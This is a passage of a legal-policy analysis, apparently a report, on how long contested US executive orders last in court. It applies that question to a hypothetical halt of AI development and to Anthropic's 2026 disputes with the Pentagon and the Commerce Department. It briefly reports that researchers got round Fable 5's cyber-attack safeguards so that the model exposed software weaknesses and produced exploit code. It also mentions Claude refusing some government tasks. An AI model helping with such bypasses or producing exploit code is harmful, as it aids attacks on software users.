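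A president who halts AI development under the Defense Production Act would say that Congress had authorized it. If a court disagreed, the government could still argue that the order falls in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority, since Congress has passed no law against halting AI. Farrier points out that in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court treated silence from Congress as a reason to side with the president. But that case concerned a settlement with Iran, and judges usually defer more to presidents in foreign affairs.

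An order to halt AI development would have an even weaker legal basis if Congress had recently voted down a bill to create that power. A president who thinks such an order may be necessary therefore takes a risk by asking Congress for the power. If the president never asks, the order's legal basis stays doubtful.

### Three measures that courts blocked almost at once

Donald Trump signed the first travel ban on Friday 27 January 2017. It barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days, supposedly to give officials time to review how they vetted visitors. Border officers began stopping travellers at airports within hours. By the next evening a judge in Brooklyn had forbidden the government to deport the people it was holding, and on 3 February a judge in Seattle blocked the main parts of the ban nationwide. Six days later an appeals court refused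 to suspend the Seattle ruling.

Trump replaced the order on 6 March. Judges blocked the second version before it took effect, though the Supreme Court let part of it operate from June. Officials wrote the third version after a worldwide review of vetting, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 2018. A government that loses in court can sometimes win later by preparing a better order properly. Here that took 17 months, and the seven days that the first ban lasted contributed very little to the eventual win.

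The orders against WeChat and TikTok never took effect. On 6 August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to prohibit dealings with the two Chinese-owned apps, starting 45 days later. WeChat users sued, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the restrictions on 19 September, the day before they were due to start. The government gave TikTok an extra week, and a judge in Washington blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September, a few hours before the deadline. Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021.

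The 45 days' notice gave the opponents all the time they needed, but a developer facing a halt order would not have that advantage. The judge in the TikTok case also found that the ban probably violated IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, so an AI developer could cite the ruling against a halt ordered under that act.

On 5 November 2021 the Biden administration's workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, required employers with at least 100 workers to have each worker vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. An appeals court stayed the rule the next day. A different appeals court took over the case and lifted the stay on 17 December, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule again on 13 January 2022. The agency had promised not to penalise anyone before 10 January, so it could enforce the rule for at most three days.

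Even so, some companies began to comply. Starbucks announced a vaccine-or-test policy for its American workers before the Supreme Court ruled, and dropped it within a week of the decision. A large company that expects the courts to uphold an order may start preparing early, but it can stop as soon as they block it.

### The tariffs, which lasted a year

In February 2025 Trump began imposing tariffs under IEEPA, which no president had used for that purpose before. The first, on Chinese goods, took effect on 4 February, and in April he added tariffs on nearly every country. Importers sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court in New York. The court refused them a temporary restraining order in April because they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm before a fuller hearing.

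On 28 May the trade court ruled that the tariffs were illegal. An appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. According to Farrier, the appeals court granted a longer stay on 10 June, then ruled against the tariffs on 29 August by seven votes to four, but suspended its decision so that the government could appeal to the Supreme Court. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three.

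By then the government had collected these tariffs for 381 days, including 268 days after it first lost in court. The tariffs lasted that long mainly because of the two appeals-court stays. The government did not have to persuade the judges that it was right to get a stay, since the same court granted the second one after ruling against it.

The tariffs served much of their purpose while they lasted. They brought in well over $100 billion, and Trump used them as leverage in trade negotiations. On the day he lost in court, he announced replacement tariffs under a 1974 trade law that allows them for 150 days.

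The government now has to refund much of the tariff money. The Supreme Court's majority did not explain how refunds should work, and Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the process would probably be a mess. Hundreds of companies had already sued to protect their claims. Court Watch's *Lawsuits Related to Trump Admin Executive Orders* stopped listing these cases individually at the end of 2025 because there were so many and they were nearly identical. In March 2026 a trade court judge ordered customs officials to calculate importers' bills without the illegal tariffs, and the customs agency began taking refund claims online in April.

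The government can repay a tariff with interest, but it can't give a developer back a month of research, and a halt order raises no revenue from which to pay compensation. A court that let importers wait for their money might therefore be less willing to make a developer wait.

### Why the durations differ

The days in this table run from the date of the order or, for the tariffs, from the day the government began collecting them.

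| Measure | Days in force before a court first blocked it | Days until a ruling settled its fate | Was the purpose met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, 6 March 1933 | No block | No ruling; Congress approved it after 3 days | Yes |
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | 21 | 55 | For eight weeks, then the strike began |
| First travel ban, 27 January 2017 | 7 | No ruling; Trump replaced it after 38 days | No |
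| WeChat and TikTok orders, 6 August 2020 | 0 | No ruling; Biden revoked them after 307 days | No |
| Eviction ban, 3 August 2021 | 23 | 23 | In small part |
| Vaccine-or-test rule, 5 November 2021 | 1 | 69 | Hardly at all |
| Emergency tariffs, 4 February 2025 | 113 | 381 | Largely, while they lasted |

Stays of court rulings explain most of the difference in how long the orders lasted. Without stays, the steel seizure would have ended after 21 days and the tariffs after about 16 weeks, and the eviction ban might have ended almost as soon as it began. When courts blocked a measure within a week, no lasting stay came in time to save it, although the vaccine rule came back briefly.

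How long an order lasts also depends on the kind of harm it causes. Judges acted fastest when officers were detaining people at airports, because no later payment could make up for that. They were slowest with the tariffs, where the harm was mostly money that the government could return. A developer's losses fall somewhere between the two. They may be permanent, but judges are unlikely to treat a rich company's lost revenue as urgently as a family stuck at an airport.

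The steel companies could ask for a restraining order on the first night partly because they were few and had good lawyers. A frontier developer would be in the same position. But the steel companies still lost three weeks because the first judge they saw denied their request.

Customs officers collected the tariffs and border officers enforced the travel ban, so neither measure needed private businesses to carry it out. The eviction ban relied on landlords and local courts, and some of them ignored it. An AI halt would rely on the developer's own engineers to shut the system down.

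A halt would also end faster than a tariff once a court struck it down. When a court strikes down a tariff or a freeze on payments, officials still have to stop collecting the money or start paying it out, and they can delay. In February 2025, for example, a judge ordered the Trump administration to lift its freeze on foreign aid, and had to issue a further order a week later after the recipients complained that the administration had not complied. A developer that wins in court can restart its own computers that night without waiting for officials to act.

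### Why famous cases mislead

These seven measures are a poor sample of doubtful orders. People remember orders that reached the Supreme Court or caused a crisis, and cases usually take a while to reach the Supreme Court. People easily forget orders that a president dropped after losing before one district judge, as well as doubtful orders that nobody challenged, which can last for years. The typical order could therefore last for more or less time than the famous ones suggest.

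The many lawsuits since January 2025 make a broader check possible. Farrier counts 225 executive orders and about 600 legal challenges in 2025 alone. But the available tallies mostly record who won, and they don't agree. Above the Law's *Rule By Lawsuit* (2025) covers 327 district court cases on orders issued up to mid-August 2025. Judges blocked the order or a related action at least in part in 232 of the 274 cases with a clear outcome, or 85%. Farrier cites a much lower share, about 30%, for district court decisions that went against the administration or halted its actions.

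Undecided cases can't explain the whole gap, since 232 is still 71% of all 327. The two counts presumably cover different periods and define a loss differently. Using either as the odds against a halt order would be unwise, and neither measures how many days an order lasted.

Above the Law also found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents granted preliminary injunctions in about 60% of cases, and judges appointed by Republican presidents in about 42%. So even in a year when the government lost most of the cases in this sample, it had a fair chance of getting through the early stage, the only one that matters for a 30-day order.

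#### A rough count of days

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions from January 20, 2025, Through March 27, 2025* (2025) lists 17 cases in which courts blocked a policy nationwide and gives the date of each ruling. The number of days between Trump signing an executive order and a court blocking it is a rough measure of how long the order lasted. Where a ruling blocked two orders, the count starts from the later one.

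| Subject of the executive order | Days from signature to the first nationwide block |
|---|---|
| Birthright citizenship | 3 |
| Funding linked to gender identity and transgender healthcare | 17 |
| Foreign aid | 24 |
| Diversity programmes | 31 |
| Refugee admissions | 39 |
| Transgender people in the armed forces | 50 |

The median order lasted about four weeks, which would be most of a 30-day halt. But this figure is probably too high for a halt order. It includes the time opponents took to sue, and some of the orders did little until agencies put them into practice. A developer whose systems were off would sue within a day or two. On the other hand, the count covers only orders that a judge blocked nationwide, so it leaves out any that survived.

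Two other cases on the list look more like a halt, because in each the government suddenly cut off money that people were relying on. On 27 January 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to pause a vast range of grants and loans, and a judge put the pause on hold the next day. On 7 February the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced a sharp cut in what it pays universities for overheads, and a judge blocked the cut three days later.

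These blocks were not always permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked 34 nationwide injunctions from the first five months of Trump's second term. A year later, 14 were still in effect. Higher courts had thrown out five and suspended two, and the rest had ended or changed in other ways. But winning an appeal after six months would be too late for an order meant to last 30 days.

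The Supreme Court took longer on average to decide emergency applications in the 2024–25 term than in the previous two terms. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, found a median of 22 days for applications outside death-penalty cases. The mean was 36 days, but eight applications in disputes over environmental rules raised it by taking about 80 days each. Applications from the Trump administration took 21 days on average.

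The Court's speed varied widely from case to case. It took three days to act in the case over the wrongful deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia and 43 days in the one over Trump's power to fire members of independent agencies. It ended the eviction ban unusually quickly, in six days, but the justices had already seen the same dispute two months earlier. A halt order would be new to them.

The administration's high success rate at the Supreme Court also leaves out some delays, because Bloomberg Law excluded applications that the justices put off deciding, such as the one over Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. The lower court's ruling stays in force until the justices decide, so for a 30-day halt, a postponement would have the same effect as a defeat.

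## What did Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show about speed?

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic challenged the same Pentagon decision in two courts. A judge in California blocked it within weeks. An appeals court in Washington left it in force, and it remained so in late November. The results differed because the government had relied on two statutes, and each required Anthropic to sue in a different court, under different rules. The two cases allow an unusually direct comparison of how long a doubtful order can last under different statutes.

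### The dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most other restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

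The Pentagon held that the armed forces decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier has no veto. It also said it could not count on Claude in an operation if Anthropic might object to how the military was using it. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said he was having Anthropic designated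 a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. No other American company had received the label before.

### California: 34 days

One of the two statutes, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, allows an ordinary lawsuit in a district court. Anthropic filed one to challenge the designation, added claims against the two social media orders, and asked for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction.

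Judge Rita Lin held a 21-minute video conference the next day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that she gave the government a week to respond and scheduled an injunction hearing for 24 March, without issuing a restraining order in the meantime. She granted the injunction on 26 March but delayed it for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit appeals court for an emergency stay.

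The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for the stay, perhaps because it saw little need for one. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers, and the ban under the other statute still applied.

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims. The government asked for another seven-day delay, but this time she refused, writing that it had obeyed the injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from doing so. A government that had halted an AI system because it thought the system was dangerous would need to seek a stay on the day a court ruled against it. If it waited, a judge could reasonably conclude that the danger was not pressing.

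The two social media orders were in force for 34 days and the formal designation for 30. Anthropic sued ten days after the posts. The two sides were still negotiating for part of that time, and on 4 March the Pentagon official Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". A developer whose systems were off would not wait ten days to sue. But even if Anthropic had sued on 28 February and the court had moved at the same pace, the injunction would have taken effect on 24 March, 25 days after the posts. A 30-day halt would have lost only its last five days.

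### Washington: more than 200 days

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic also filed there on 9 March and asked for an emergency stay late on 11 March. The court refused on 8 April, 28 days after that request. A 30-day halt challenged in the same way would have been nearly over by the time the court declined to suspend it.

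On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit decided the request for a stay on the balance of harms alone, without deciding whether the ban was legal. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and said they had found little precedent. They saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial and "relatively contained", while a stay would have made the military keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted during an armed conflict.

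This suggests that a weak legal basis doesn't always lead to a quick defeat. When a president uses a statute in a new way, there may be no earlier ruling that plainly forbids it. Judges who are unsure about the law can postpone the legal question and weigh the harms, and on national security they tend to trust the government's account of those harms.

None of the three judges noted a dissent from the April order. One of them, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at oral argument on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and she dissented in September when the court upheld it. This gives defenders of a doubtful halt order a strong example, because a judge who concluded that the ban was unlawful had apparently gone along with leaving it in place while the case continued.

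The court agreed in April to expedite the case but took another 170 days to rule. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the judges asked for more briefs after the argument and the last brief arrived in August. The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
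| Anthropic sues | 9 March | 9 March |
| Ruling on emergency relief | 26 March, for Anthropic (in effect from 2 April) | 8 April, for the government |
| Ruling on the law | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government |
| Days in force | 34 for the social media orders, 30 for the designation | 206 by the September ruling, 262 by 20 November |

### Why the courts disagreed

Differences in the statutes' wording are part of the answer. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that a company does not do this by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, which makes it easier for the government to argue that the act applies.

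Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the *Esquel* opinion on export controls, used all of that latitude. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with no bad motive required, so Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude did not matter. Henderson answered that Congress was worried about hostile actors who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a security risk of any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

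The courts also disagreed about motive and about notice, and both questions would come up in a lawsuit over a halt order.

#### Motive

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited officials' statements, such as Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance", and conduct that she thought did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Only three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a threat that makes sense only if Claude was valuable to the military. Michael kept negotiating after describing the company as a hostile party, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

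In the September opinion, also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for an ordinary business reason, its refusal of an essential contract term, and not for its views on regulating AI. The majority also gave more weight than Lin had to past trouble with Claude. The model had refused some tasks for government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about its use in an overseas operation. Lin had considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals came from a commercial version that Anthropic worked to fix, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

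A judge like Lin would find it easy to rule against a president who halted an AI company after months of insulting it, or who let federal agencies keep using the supposedly dangerous system during the halt.

#### Notice

The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to answer the accusation before the ban took effect. Lin held that the Constitution requires such a chance unless the matter is urgent, and that the government had shown no urgency. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael's main fear in the memo was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running on military systems, and could have explained this if asked. Michael repeated the fear in a court statement on 17 March, but had dropped it by 24 March.

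The D.C. Circuit did not object to the lack of warning. The 2018 act lets the Pentagon delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and the majority was satisfied that officials had informed Anthropic promptly and let it contest the ban afterwards. The reconsideration was slow. On 4 June, three months after the designation, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision.

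Even under Lin's stricter approach, a halt order without warning could be lawful. Her example of urgency was freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, because a group that knows a freeze is coming will move the money first. Similarly, a developer that knew a halt was coming could copy its model to another site or rush to finish a training run. Officials could argue on the first day that warning a developer would carry this risk, but only if they already had evidence that the system was dangerous.

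A court might leave the halt in place even if it found a procedural mistake. Lin cited three cases in which the D.C. Circuit found that the government had skipped a required step but sent the decision back to be redone without cancelling it. She cancelled the Pentagon's designation because she thought it was wrong in substance as well.

### The damage before the injunction

Federal agencies obeyed Trump's post almost at once. That Friday, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended access to all Anthropic models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The agency that looks after the country's nuclear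 weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to drop Anthropic, most of them within hours of the post.

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

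Most of that loss was a forecast, and the injunction came before anyone could test it. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring. The D.C. Circuit noted signs that the dispute had brought the company customers, such as Claude's climb to second place in the app store.

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, announced in a social media post, had the weakest legal basis of all. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised it, and did not try to defend it. But they refused to agree to an injunction against it, and Hegseth never withdrew it. The ban officially lasted 34 days, like Trump's order, but its practical reach shrank sooner, because the formal designation covered only work for the Pentagon, and Amodei told customers so on 5 March. Still, for about a week, the post had left Anthropic's customers unsure whether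 they could keep both Claude and their military contracts.

### How doubtful was the ban that survived?

The government won in the D.C. Circuit, although outside groups filed 15 briefs for Anthropic and only one brief supported the government. The signatories supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, retired military officers, former national security officials, and Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had written about the Defense Production Act threat.

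Briefs are a poor measure of expert opinion because people who are content with an order rarely file briefs about it. Someone who called the designation "probably unlawful" in March would have been right in California and, so far, wrong in Washington. White House lawyers who expect to lose a case over a halt order may likewise be mistaken, especially if it goes to judges who defer heavily on national security.

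The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to take it. Even if Anthropic wins, the ban will have lasted at least 262 days.

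In April, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal in the California case at the government's request. It told the government to file its next motion within 21 days of the end of the Washington case. The appeal was still open in October.

### What carries over to a halt order

Citing two statutes at the start helped the Pentagon because Anthropic had to win twice. Lin's injunction let Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 act. In the Harvard case, President Trump tried a new legal basis only after losing on the old one, and gained almost no time.

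A president could try the same with a halt by pairing an order under the Defense Production Act with one under Section 706 of the Communications Act. The developer might then have to win in two courts, as Anthropic had to. Section 706 is a far-fetched basis for closing a data centre, but it might keep a halt in force for a few weeks, because the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay without assessing the strength of the government's legal case.

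Courts would probably be less patient with a halt order. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and even Lin agreed that it may choose its own suppliers. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to tell the military what to buy during a conflict, but suspending a halt order would not make the government buy or use anything. A halt would also harm the developer far more than the "relatively contained" loss that the D.C. Circuit described, because the developer could not do its main work. But evidence that an AI system was escaping control would be a much stronger reason to defer to the government than a disagreement over contract terms.

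The measures against Anthropic also stopped no AI development, so they bought no time of the kind a halt is meant to buy. They limited who could buy Claude, but the company's researchers carried on as before. On 7 April, five weeks into the Pentagon's ban and the day before the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, Anthropic announced a cybersecurity project built on Mythos.

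## What happened when Anthropic was ordered to cut off two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer in less than five hours. Commerce eased the order after two weeks and lifted it after 18 days, once it had reached a deal with Anthropic. No court ruled on the order. This is the closest the United States has come to a halt order, although it did not stop Anthropic from developing new models.

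### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

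Officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over which foreign organisations could use Mythos and cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

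The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

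According to the Anthropic source, the 90-minute deadline came with the phone call and ran out at 2:30 p.m., though some later accounts attach it to the written order. Both models were still running when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., so Anthropic let an informal deadline pass but obeyed a formal order the same evening.

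Lutnick's is-informed letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving either model to anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) shows. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable both models for all customers.

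The government had asked Anthropic by phone to withdraw both models completely. The written order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its American users, so it cut off everyone. A developer that can check nationality could respond to the same order by cutting off only foreigners, so a president can't count on such an order to bring about a full withdrawal again.

### Did Commerce have the power?

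*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is an export regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before.

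The wording of section 4817 helps the government because it lists "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control (FindLaw's copy), and this is what Lutnick did. But the statute covers technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked what it would take for Commerce to lift the order.

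Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for responding with a worldwide licence requirement. Commerce has sent is-informed letters to chip companies fairly regularly, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters dealt with specific buyers.

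#### Is using a model remotely an export?

If using Fable 5 over the internet is not an export, Commerce had no power to forbid it under either provision.

On 15 June, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". In his analysis, the model's weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them. The model's replies might also count as technology, because the regulations define it to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could cover help with a cyberattack. Rozenshtein was much less sure that Commerce could control all remote use. He thought it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous replies from foreigners, and that only a complete ban would therefore work.

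Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, made the government's case more broadly, arguing that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology and are meant for things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay came out after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so it could draw on the letter's text, which Rozenshtein had not seen. The letter placed controls on the models themselves. It did not mention individual replies or name any controlled item that the replies might help someone build, so it gave little support to the theory that replies are technology.

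The essay also looks at how Commerce has treated similar cases. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a "release" of it. The regulations also let companies give object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to foreigners in the United States without this counting as an export.

Commerce could reply that remote users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations exempt object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review therefore doubts that the possibility of distillation makes access a release.

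Commerce's own past statements may be the best evidence against the order. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. All three were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. That suggests many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

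The order was therefore somewhere between legally arguable and probably unlawful, and the letter's wording puts it closer to the latter. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". It might still have survived in court, because a challenger would probably have had to meet the strict *ultra vires* test, and old advisory opinions might not have been enough to satisfy it.

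### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software, and that in one case it also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. They disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and its former AI czar, said the bypass gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic knew someone might get around the safeguards and released the model anyway. Another source said the company initially responded to Amazon's report by saying it would do nothing because the problem wasn't real. Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix it and said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

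Anthropic then tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

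Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) helps explain why Anthropic's comparison would not have satisfied everyone. The comparison is a good defence if a government restricts only models that add to what attackers can already do, but it is irrelevant if the government restricts any model with a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the stricter approach, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

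Officials seem to have leaned towards the stricter approach, but only for the most capable models. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos. On that view, officials were worried more about what somebody else might extract next than about what Amazon's researchers had extracted. That fear is reasonable, but a single narrow bypass is weak evidence for it.

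### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated with the government. Its senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and were due to meet Commerce officials the next day. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

Lutnick eased the order on Friday 26 June. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mayer Brown adds that the new letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5.

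On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Who was cut off on 12 June | From which model | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable 5 | 1 July |
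| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | Anthropic was still arranging this on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 from 30 June |

In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

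#### The lawsuit that no judge decided

Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, even though it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. The Next Web reports that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not do their jobs without Anthropic's models.

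Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control act. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model. Its complaint also raised the sanctions law's exemption for informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

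Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyers describe how the case ended and mention no ruling. No court appears to have ruled on the directive at any stage, so no judgment would prevent Commerce from sending a similar letter again.

Anthropic could have sued much sooner than Legion but might not have gained anything. If it had sued on 13 June and the case had moved as fast as its California suit against the Pentagon, the judge would have ruled on 30 June, the day the controls ended anyway. But a judge who acted as fast as the one in the Harvard case could have restored access that weekend.

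### Does the episode support the argument for buying time?

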